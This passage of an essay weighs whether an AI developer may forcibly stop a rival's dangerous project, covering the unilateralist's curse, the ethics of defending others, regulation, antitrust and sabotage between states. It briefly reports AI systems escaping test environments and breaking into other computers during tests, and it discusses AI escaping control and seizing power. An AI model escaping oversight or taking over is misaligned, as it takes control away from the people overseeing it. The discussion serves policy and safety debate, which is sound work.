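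Much of the argument's strength comes from the word "eventually", because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If there is a 5% chance each year that some careless project kills everyone, the chance of surviving for 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Walzer's maxim "who can, should" implies that whoever can remove a danger ought to do so. If that is right, Alder may have a duty to act as well as a permission.

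*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a dilemma for a world that has learned to make AI follow orders. If nobody stops powerful AI from spreading, many people will own one, and whoever attacks first will probably win. But if AI improves fairly slowly, stopping the spread will be risky or bloody. A commenter replied that these claims conflict, because if the first attacker wins, stopping the spread can't be very difficult. The dilemma remains, though, because an attack can succeed and still kill a great many people.

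The case also depends on how a conflict between AIs would go. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* lists conditions that make a pre-emptive act necessary, including that attack is easier than defence and that superior intelligence beats superior resources, and says they probably hold. If they don't, Alder could protect people from Birch's system without destroying it. For example, its AI could design vaccines against an engineered virus, or shut down only systems that had attacked someone.

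Going straight for one decisive act may also make the problem harder. *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that the idea of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

### Ending the danger without deciding the future

Nate Soares defended the possibility of a pivotal act in "Don't Leave Your Fingerprints on the Future" (2022). He began with the objection that a small group shouldn't have so much control over everyone's fate. He agreed that, ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of superintelligence. But he thought no such collaboration existed, so preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He also doubted that a committee would design the future well.

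Soares then argued that the group may stop other people from destroying the world but must not decide what the world becomes afterwards. Once the danger is over, it should hand that decision to some healthy process that lets people's values develop. Humanity could then study its options for as long as it liked before making any lasting decision.

Soares wants the group to be exempt from the rule against sabotage without having a larger say over the future. A firefighter has a licence of this kind. He may break down your door and soak your carpets, but this doesn't entitle him to choose their replacements.

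He admitted that the temptation to keep the power would be enormous, but gave three reasons for hope. Solving alignment takes unusual competence and good sense, and he expected people with those qualities to be more willing to give power away. Most people would also do badly by their own standards if they locked in their present opinions, because they would lose what they might have learned later. And as far as he knew, all the serious alignment researchers were already trying not to leave their own mark on the future.

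Soares's last reason concerns researchers, but the people who control a superintelligence may be chief executives, investors or generals. He also seems to have become less trusting. In 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was not living up to its ideals.

### Can a company do one without the other?

After Alder's attack, Birch's staff would still know how to build AI, and they could buy new computers. A firefighter can leave when the fire is out, but Alder would have to keep them, and everyone else on Earth, from building it for as long as the danger lasted. That would mean watching laboratories, deciding which research was too dangerous, and overruling governments that disagreed. One of Critch's readers concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the developer into a world government.

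Alder could try to keep its rule narrow by building a system that blocks dangerous AI and otherwise leaves people alone. But somebody would have to define "dangerous", and the definition might determine whether a hospital could improve its diagnostic software, or whether a small country could build an AI to defend itself against a large one.

Alder would also have to choose the healthy process. If it handed the future to a world assembly, India would have about 0.5% of the votes under one vote per country and about 18% under one vote per person. Both systems have reasonable defenders, and the choice between them could decide what happens to religion, property and war. Leaving the future open isn't neutral either. One reader of Soares's essay, who shared his dislike of fixing values in place, pointed out that a free future might include torture.

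The Roman Republic tried to keep emergency power from becoming permanent by appointing dictators who normally had to give up the office within six months. This worked for a long time, partly because other Romans had armies and offices of their own. It stopped working when Julius Caesar became too strong for anyone to remove, and in 44 BC he became dictator for life. Alder could sincerely promise to step down, but if its AI could defeat everyone else, nobody could hold it to the promise. So the two licences can be separated only if somebody other than Alder can take the power back.

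### What the plan does before anyone acts

Critch thought that merely intending a pivotal act would do harm. Several years before Alder has superintelligence, for example, its leaders might already have decided to shut down every competitor as soon as they can.

A developer that plans to stop its rivals by force needs to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to trust other institutions, which then don't want to work with them. As the company grows, its employees know one another less well, and a new recruit who doubts the plan starts to look like a traitor. If the company builds superintelligence, the staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, which leaves less time to check that it is safe.

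Employees also change jobs, so Birch will probably hear about the plan. It will then know that losing the race could mean losing its property too, and that a botched attack could injure its staff. Critch expected frightened rivals to become more desperate and take more risks. The plan would therefore raise the multiplier that competition applies to the danger from every developer. Governments would also have reason to be frightened, because a company that could disable any competitor's computers could probably disable an army's.

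Critch agreed that the world mustn't let careless projects continue, but he argued that this doesn't require the first developer to stop them by itself. Long before Alder has a superintelligence, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential people who doubted the danger, and they can then help regulate the industry. Critch thought humanity should have some means of shutting down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he objected to AI developers planning to provide and use it themselves.

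### Critch's critics

Most of the replies were about whether governments would act. One commenter wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people consider pivotal acts because they have no way to make the United Nations care. Others noted that governments had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and still hadn't banned it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, since a ban should be far easier than controlling AI.

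A year later, the commenter who had raised this comparison conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, and that this counted somewhat against his prediction. Laws on frontier AI have since taken effect in California and the European Union. This is some evidence for Critch, though it doesn't show that any government would stop a system like Birch's in time.

The same commenter complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. Critch answered that this ignored the lead-up to the act, since nobody could build a project capable of it without causing panic. The commenter replied that, even allowing for how others would react, aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely. Neither of them had a model that could settle this. Another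 critic doubted that intending to act alone would speed up the race much, because companies already have many other reasons to hurry.

One commenter suggested a more moderate norm, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to be able to perform one should do it. The commenter argued that this norm would do little harm, since bad people will seize power whatever the norms are. But nearly everyone who runs an AI company thinks they are a good person. If the industry accepted the norm, every developer would have to treat whoever was in the lead as a possible attacker, and the fear Critch described would return.

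Another commenter saw a trade-off between technical and political ability. A developer with no political support would need an AI that could overpower everyone, which would be extremely hard to make safe, while one with strong support might manage with a much weaker AI. This trade-off favours Critch's later proposal in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many people and institutions change the world's course through many separate acts. Coordinating them would take more work, but none of them would have to take such an extreme risk.

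### How it looks to everyone else

Even if Alder's system were perfectly safe, other people might see its launch as an attack. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a post from 2023, argues that an AI aligned with its makers would give their values an immense advantage over everyone else's. People who hold other values might choose to fight rather than accept this.

The author asks you to imagine standing beside a button that will launch such an AI. One at a time, each of the world's eight billion people hears what will happen if you press it, then receives a gun and permission to shoot you. You can't press the button until the last person has left. The author guesses that someone would shoot you before the hundredth person's turn.

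This gives every person a veto, and some people would probably shoot a doctor who was about to release a cure for malaria. So the story doesn't show that the people who shoot are right. But it does suggest that Alder should expect violent resistance, and Alder has to count the victims when it works out how many lives it would save.

The resistance might also come before Alder acts. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe a "Hobbesian Trap", in which nobody wants a conflict but everyone has a reason to strike first because they fear that someone else will. They were writing about defences against nanotechnology, but the same fear could affect Alder's neighbours. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give a rival state a monopoly on power.

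Peterson and colleagues call a takeover by a single AI a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. They argue that people who knew how to control such a system should use that knowledge to spread many AIs among many owners, so that none could dominate. Alder would reply that spreading them this way would give one of them a careless owner. The disagreement depends on whether many ordinary AIs could contain a dangerous one, which nobody has been able to test with superintelligences.

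A commenter on the 2023 post objected that its argument would make industrialisation an act of aggression too, since factories changed the lives of people who had never agreed to them. The objection is a good defence of a company that sells AI to willing customers and obeys the law, but not of Alder, which would be breaking other people's machines.

### The rules for defending other people

Most moral philosophers think you may use force to protect other people from an unjust threat, within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two common justifications. The first is that a person who is wrongly trying to kill someone has no right against the force needed to stop him. Philosophers say he is "liable" to that force. The second is that harming an innocent person may be the lesser evil, as when you divert a runaway trolley from five people towards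 one. The good must then be much greater than the harm, because the innocent person keeps all his rights.

Alder would need both justifications. Birch's leaders may be liable, but a hospital that relies on Birch's models has done nothing wrong, and its patients could die when the computers stop.

Birch's leaders may also have good reasons to believe their system is safe. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) counts people who justifiably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no harm among "minimally responsible threateners". Philosophers disagree about whether you may kill such a person in self-defence. But Alder only wants to break some computers, so Birch's leaders would have a fairly weak complaint if the threat were real.

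**A real and imminent threat.** Alder can't easily show that the threat is real. Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that all self-defence is pre-emptive, because it comes before the act it responds to, and that philosophers have written almost nothing about how sure the defender has to be. The traditional rule requires the attack to be imminent. Some scholars would ask instead whether the defender needs to act now. Their rule suits AI better, since nobody may be able to stop Birch's system once it is running. But the earlier Alder acts, the weaker its evidence will be. Alder is guessing at the risk from outside Birch, and if Birch disappeared, Alder's own success would be worth a fortune.

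**Necessity.** A defender must choose the least harmful option with a good enough chance of working. Alder is not permitted to attack if it could persuade Birch's engineers to stop by showing them its evidence. Alder's past choices matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who destroys his own Taser and can then save himself only by shooting his attacker dead. Alder would be in a similar position if it had spent years lobbying against laws that would have let a government stop Birch.

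Alder may even have provoked the threat, by racing so hard that Birch cut its safety tests. The philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that someone who deliberately provokes an attack loses the right to defend himself against it. But billions of other people did nothing to provoke this threat, and it would be strange to let them die because Alder had behaved badly. Alder's behaviour is a better reason to punish it afterwards than to forbid it from rescuing them.

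**Proportion.** The harm must not be excessive compared with the good. Suppose the attack has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people, which comes to 100 million expected deaths. If the attack removed a 20% risk of extinction, it would save 1.6 billion lives on average. If it only delayed Birch for a year, reducing the risk from 20% to 19%, it would save 80 million and do more harm than good. So Alder has to know how much the attack would reduce the risk, as well as how dangerous Birch is.

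Some philosophers add that you may not defend people who validly refuse your help. On one version of this rule, you leave out the benefit to anyone who refuses when judging proportionality. If 90% of the world refused, Alder could still count the other 800 million people, and a 20% risk of death for them means 160 million expected deaths, so refusal might not make the attack disproportionate. Refusal would matter more after the attack, because people who accept a rescue haven't agreed to be ruled by the rescuer.

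Private people should normally leave force to the police or another authority if it can act in time. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), even states should use force only as a last resort and should stop when the threat ends.

A private developer would hardly ever meet this condition, because if it has time to prepare an attack, it almost certainly has time to warn a government. It might have a case if officials couldn't respond in time or were running the reckless project themselves. Its case is much weaker if officials looked at its evidence and disagreed, because an elected government that decides not to act is different from one that can't act in time.

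### The rival's case against the developer

Suppose Alder believes it meets every condition for using force. Birch might believe the same about attacking Alder, because its scientists think Alder's superintelligence has a 20% chance of escaping control and have heard that Alder plans to attack. If anyone may use force against a company that endangers everyone, Birch may attack Alder now.

Alder could say that it is less dangerous than Birch. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that when several people share responsibility for a threat and the burden of preventing it can't be divided, the most responsible person should bear all of it, even if the difference in responsibility is slight. But Birch thinks Alder is the more dangerous one. Neither company can measure the difference, so if they fought, the one with better weapons would win, and its AI might not be the safer one.

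Alder could also say that its system has worked safely for a year, so it no longer threatens anyone. Birch would have trouble checking this. The escapes from test environments that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 show that developers can be wrong about what their own AI will do. Even a perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligned AI carries catastrophic risks of its own, because people with a near-monopoly on it might have far more power than any current technology gives anyone.

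An aggressor normally has no right to fight back against justified defence, so if Alder is in the right, Birch has to let it break the computers. Innocent people may have that right. In one version of the trolley case, the man on the side-track can save himself by stopping the person who is about to divert the trolley towards him. Many people think he may do so, although some philosophers disagree. Patients in a hospital that runs on Birch's models are in much the same position, so Alder's attack and their resistance might both be justified.

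Alder could avoid the charge of inconsistency by shutting down its own project first. But it would then lose the superintelligence it needed for the attack, and without that it couldn't stop everyone else from building one.

Neither company has an impartial judge. Saunders doubts that people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. Alder's leaders would be judging their own system against a competitor's, and a judgment in their own favor would make them the most powerful people alive.

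### Five labs and one mistake

Even honest and unselfish developers would attack too often. Suppose five labs could each launch an attack that would be a mistake, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its attack justified. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one attacks is 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, the action happens too often, because one party's misjudgment is enough to cause it. If *N* parties each have an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

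| Labs able to attack | Each wrong 2% of the time | Each wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

Real labs read the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent. If they always made the same mistakes, an attack would be no more likely with five labs than with one. The model also leaves out the selfish reasons real labs have to attack.

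The paper's examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting, but the rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the curse. The parties can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, although rivals may be unwilling to and may still disagree afterwards. A lab can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others have decided not to act, so it should assume that they have and ask what they might have noticed that it missed.

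In one of the paper's models, a party that is the only one able to act should do so whenever it estimates the value of acting to be above zero. If two parties are able to act, each should wait for an estimate more than 0.54 standard deviations of their errors above zero, and if there are four, more than one standard deviation. So the more labs are able to attack, the stronger the evidence each needs.

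The parties can also agree not to decide alone. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only when they believe a majority would approve. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority of the five labs would approve the mistaken attack only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

But a vote among five companies leaves out nearly everyone the attack would affect. The vote may also favour attacking, because labs that disliked the idea probably never developed the ability to attack. The paper mentions both problems but doesn't settle who should vote.

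### When waiting is the worse mistake

A rule against acting alone can be too strict. Suppose the attack is necessary, all five labs have to agree to it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. There is then a 41% chance that at least one blocks it and Birch's system goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. A majority vote would again go wrong less than 1% of the time, so if there is time to hold one, it protects against both unnecessary attacks and wrongly blocked ones.

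Bostrom and colleagues also consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They accept that acting alone can do good where people are too deferential to authority, as scholars may have been in past centuries.

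Ellsberg gave people information and let them decide what to do, whereas Alder would make the decision for everyone else. Cases like Ellsberg's therefore support a developer publishing evidence that its colleagues want to hide, but they do little to justify sabotaging a rival.

The hardest case is an emergency with no time for a vote. Suppose the only choices are to let any of the five labs attack or to let none of them, and that each lab misjudges 10% of the time, whether or not the emergency is real. If half of apparent emergencies were real, it would be better to let the labs act unless a mistaken attack was more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed emergency. If only one in a hundred were real, letting them act would be better only if a missed emergency was more than 40 times as bad as a mistaken attack.

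Extinction may well be that much worse, but a harm that large lets anyone who is frightened enough justify an attack on weak evidence. The calculation also leaves out the harm Critch described, since labs that knew they might be attacked would race harder and might strike first. So developers shouldn't have a standing permission to attack one another, and they shouldn't plan to.

Still, suppose Birch's system has already escaped and is killing people, no government can respond in time, and Alder can stop it without hurting anyone. Few people would want Alder to wait. Alder should do only what is needed to stop the system, then let someone else take control of the AI it used, give its evidence to a court, and accept the verdict.

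## Who may rightly halt an AI project, and what may a developer do to bring that about?

If developers shouldn't stop one another by force, somebody else needs the right to stop a project that is too dangerous to continue. A football referee, for example, has the right to send off a player even when she has misjudged his tackle, while a spectator who saw it perfectly doesn't. Legitimacy gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others, and it is different from deciding well.

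A public body is legitimate when the law gives it the power it uses, it follows a fair procedure, and the people it affects can hold it to account. Suppose an inspector closes a restaurant because of rats. A statute lets her do it, she has to tell the owner what she found and hear his answer, and voters can replace the council that employs her. If she closed it because the owner had insulted the mayor, she would be using a real power for a purpose the law doesn't allow. Judge Lin found that the American government had done something like this when it punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

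A rival developer fails all these tests. Alder has no legal power to close Birch, wouldn't give it a hearing, and answers to its own shareholders. Alder's scientists might still be right about the danger, so they should take their evidence to a body that can act on it.

### A risk that crosses borders

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another country. Canada had to pay compensation and limit the fumes. The ruling gave the United States a claim against Canada, in Hohfeld's sense, but no power to close the smelter.

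The American government plainly has the authority to shut down an AI laboratory in California. Foreigners might miss out on new medicines as a result, but hardly anyone thinks a country needs the world's permission to stop a dangerous activity on its own soil. Letting the activity continue is harder to justify, because Americans can't consent to the risk for everyone else. An American licence therefore doesn't fully justify a developer in exposing a farmer in Malawi to that risk.

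### What existing bodies can do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An elected parliament helped write these rules, and a company can challenge the Commission in court.

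But the Commission's powers mainly concern models a company sells in Europe. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how much this covers. A ban on European sales would not help if a company lost control of a system it never meant to sell.

American courts could go further and order companies to stop. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. A court has to hear both sides and give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. If the non-profits won an injunction, the companies would have to obey it whether or not their rivals abroad also stopped.

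But the suit faces serious obstacles. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a future catastrophe. It is also not obvious that a judge should use a law about business practices to decide whether anybody may build superintelligence. A narrower order would suit a court better. For example, if a company's models had broken into other people's computers during tests, a judge might forbid the company to repeat the tests until it had fixed the cause.

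The White House has relied on companies' promises. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

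The Accord at first set no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies accepted in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

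The auditors have no deadline, and the Accord gives nobody the power to stop a model that fails an audit, though it does make a broken promise easier to notice. Stan also names Emil Michael as a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord. Michael represented the Department of War in its dispute with Anthropic, so a company that reports a problem to the task force is reporting partly to a customer it may have quarrelled with. A law that gave the task force real powers would need to address that conflict of interest.

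| Body | What it could halt in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The sale of a model in the EU | Models that stay inside the laboratory |
| American courts | Whatever existing law forbids | The law wasn't written for this danger |
| White House, under the Accord | Nothing | The promises are voluntary |
| US Congress | Nothing until it passes a law, which could cover training | It moves slowly, and the president can veto |
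| A world authority | Nothing | It doesn't exist |

### A treaty, or one project for everyone

A treaty could fill the last row. The draft agreement on preventing premature superintelligence would have countries limit the scale of AI training, track the chips it requires and restrict some research. Lifland names it as one possible basis for a deal with China. Because signatory states would have consented to these limits, inspectors would have a much better claim to enter a data centre than any company or foreign army has.

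Countries can act at home without waiting for a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing American companies would also somewhat slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil and worse methods to steal. A domestic law might therefore reduce the United States' lead by less than the law's opponents fear, and would give officials some practice before they tried to enforce the same limits across borders.

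In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to everyone else. He hopes the whole world would eventually join. The coalition wouldn't need authority over outsiders to deny them chips, because a seller may normally decline to sell. But a country that joined only because it couldn't get chips otherwise would have accepted the coalition's rules under pressure, and it would be fairer to let such countries help write them.

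A more radical plan is to allow only one project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other such work and share the benefits of the consortium's work. Bostrom and colleagues consider the related possibility that, if countries were about to fail disastrously to cooperate, it might be worth giving one actor enough of an advantage to "stabilize the world". They say this could mean centralising control of the technology, or only monitoring it closely enough to catch a dangerous project in time.

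A monopoly's engineers could do what would be a crime for anyone else, and its member states would stop its competitors by law. This seems to create the privileged developer that Yudkowsky and others say can't exist. But public bodies would have granted the engineers their exemption, as they do for ambulance drivers. The exemption wouldn't be a reason to give the engineers' own preferences more weight, just as being a country's only lawful printer of banknotes doesn't entitle someone to keep some.

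The permission could be hard to take back. A government can dismiss the banknote printer, but a project with the world's only superintelligence might be stronger than all the governments that set it up. Suppose that five separate projects each carry an independent 5% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A single project that took its time might have an accident risk of only 10%. But if there were also a 15% chance that its controllers would use it to seize power, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, so the monopoly would be no safer overall.

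So the members would have to keep real control. They might keep the computers in several countries and require most members to approve each training run, so that neither the staff nor the host government could continue alone. Amodei argues that powerful AI can't safely be entrusted entirely to governments or to companies, and that each needs checks. That is also a reason to be wary of a project that combines the powers of both.

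Countries have turned down a similar bargain before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. Neither trusted the other, and the plan failed. A country that leads in AI would face the same question of when to hand over its best models.

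### Sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes what states might do without an agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and later joined Meta. They think the fear of sabotage would deter every state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

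The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying on the project and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could attack the power supply and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, also doubted that mutual sabotage would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival might not notice that a training run had gone far enough to warrant sabotage until it was too late to stop it. Sabotage might also do only temporary damage, because the project could keep copies of its model elsewhere and its scientists would remember their methods.

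Both problems weaken the threat. If a state has a 50% chance of noticing a project in time and a 50% chance of stopping it, three projects in four will succeed, and a government might well gamble on those odds. To stop nine in ten, the state would need about a 95% chance of each (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9). Fear of retaliation could still deter a government that expected to succeed, but everybody else should fear retaliation between nuclear powers.

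Hendrycks has since defended deterrence as the best option available. It may be better than letting one government take sole control without resistance, but it looks worse than a treaty with inspectors, since it does nothing about a project that goes wrong by accident before anyone notices it.

Most of the argument against private force applies to states too. A government that wants to bomb a foreign data centre is judging its own case, may be attacking people who have threatened nobody, and gains power if it succeeds. The unilateralist's curse is no weaker for states. Bostrom and colleagues leave out of their policy advice anything that would give two parties more reason to harm each other, since nobody would want both parties to follow it.

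A state has some advantages over a company. A democratic state answers to its citizens, and any state can offer a treaty before it threatens anyone. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack and lets the Security Council authorise force against other threats to peace. But training a model isn't an armed attack, and the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto the council's decisions.

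In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret programme, so it may not have made Israel safer. The same could happen with AI, since a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its computers underground.

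A state therefore has the authority to close a laboratory within its borders, but not in another country. There, it may use force only under roughly the conditions that apply to anyone who defends others, and it has an added duty to try diplomacy, which it can do far better than a company can.

### Persuading people

A developer that believes a rival's project should stop can start by saying so. It can show its evidence to the rival's engineers, brief officials in several countries and publish what it finds. None of these steps needs special authority, because people remain free to disagree. Amodei writes that when the public becomes worried because companies have been open about the risks, this is "democratic accountability working as it should".

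Warnings can also be good for business. A company that calls AI terrifyingly powerful is telling customers that its product works, and if it adds that only careful companies should build AI, it is recommending itself. Readers can tell whether a warning is more than marketing by checking whether the company publishes evidence that hurts its own sales, and whether outsiders can verify that evidence. A report that a rival's model helped with a virus is more convincing from a company that has run the same test on its own model and published the result.

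AI companies that speak candidly about the dangers of their work take a legal risk. The non-profits suing in San Francisco cite the companies' own warnings, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the next chief executive to say less. Courts and legislators could reduce this problem by treating companies that hide a danger more harshly than those that report it.

### Asking for rules

A developer may also lobby for a law that would stop its rivals. This risks regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. If every frontier model had to pass tests that cost $20 million, that would be about 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

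Amodei proposed in June that qualified outsiders should test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The testers could be officials or private bodies that the government licensed and inspected. After testing, the government could block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. He wanted to confine this power to the four dangers and protect it from political favouritism.

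By November Amodei was asking for more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the government could now stop a training run inside a company as well as a release, and describes this as close to a licence to train. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process so that officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions. He also preferred limits on dangerous capabilities to limits on computing power, because a company that reached a capability limit could continue by making its model safer.

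This fits the requirements for legitimacy fairly well, because a legislature would grant the power, companies would know the procedure, and a court could presumably review the result. It also closes the biggest gap in the European rules. Parekh contrasts it with an essay published the same day, in which OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities but did not assign any government to enforce them.

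As Karpf complained, Anthropic could benefit from rules like these. Its coalition of democracies would also keep the best chips away from Chinese competitors. Amodei complained in September that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture just for supporting regulation. But rules that benefit a company can also benefit the public, as a law against poisoned beer benefits both breweries that already sell safe beer and everyone who drinks beer.

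One can tell whether a proposal is for the public by asking whether the company proposing it would still want it after falling to fourth place. A rule that stops any model with a given dangerous capability, whoever trained it, passes this test, but a rule that reserves AI for firms with a long safety record fails, since today's leaders would support it and a newcomer never could. The government can help by paying for small companies' tests. It also helps if the government employs enough experts of its own, because officials who have to ask Anthropic how to measure a danger will probably adopt Anthropic's measure.

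A company that is serious about limits should also accept enforcement it didn't design. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. If a company campaigns for a new agency while its lawyers fight every existing one, it probably wants a regulator it can influence.

### Agreeing to slow down

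Developers could agree among themselves to slow down, but this is legally risky in the United States, where Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A slowdown can look much like a cartel, because each company delays spending billions on its next model while its subscribers keep paying for the old one.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, seeking an injunction and triple damages. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm to people who pay for the companies' products.

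Without leaked emails, the consumer plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. According to Stan, Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are fake.

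A sincere fear of harm may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress had chosen competition and an industry couldn't exempt itself. AI companies can reply that they would be setting a safety standard and would still compete on price. That reply is stronger for an agreement to test models for bioweapons risks than for an agreement to delay their release by six months.

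AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety or whether companies need special protection.

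The breadth of the exemption is a good indication of its purpose. A narrow exemption would let companies agree on when a named dangerous capability should stop a training run. It would end on a fixed date, an official would attend the meetings and publish the terms, and new companies could join on the same conditions. The companies would not need to discuss prices, wages or customers. If they insisted that the exemption cover those topics too, or refused to move any of the money they saved into safety work, they would look like a cartel.

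AI developers also have a lawful way to act together now. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly lobby for a law, even one that restrains competition. So Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can together ask Congress to slow them all down. This takes longer than a private deal, but a law would also bind companies that didn't want it, and the legislators who passed it would answer to voters.

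### Refusing to sell

A company can sometimes slow a project by refusing to supply it. A chip maker could decline to sell to a careless laboratory, and a developer could refuse to let a rival's engineers use its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies were based. It gave up some revenue, but it also withheld its product from possible competitors.

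American law generally lets a company choose its customers, though a monopolist has less freedom. An agreement among several suppliers to boycott the same customer is much more likely to be illegal. The moral position is similar. If all the makers of a chip that a project needs refused to sell it to the project, they would shut the project down, and that decision belongs to a public body.

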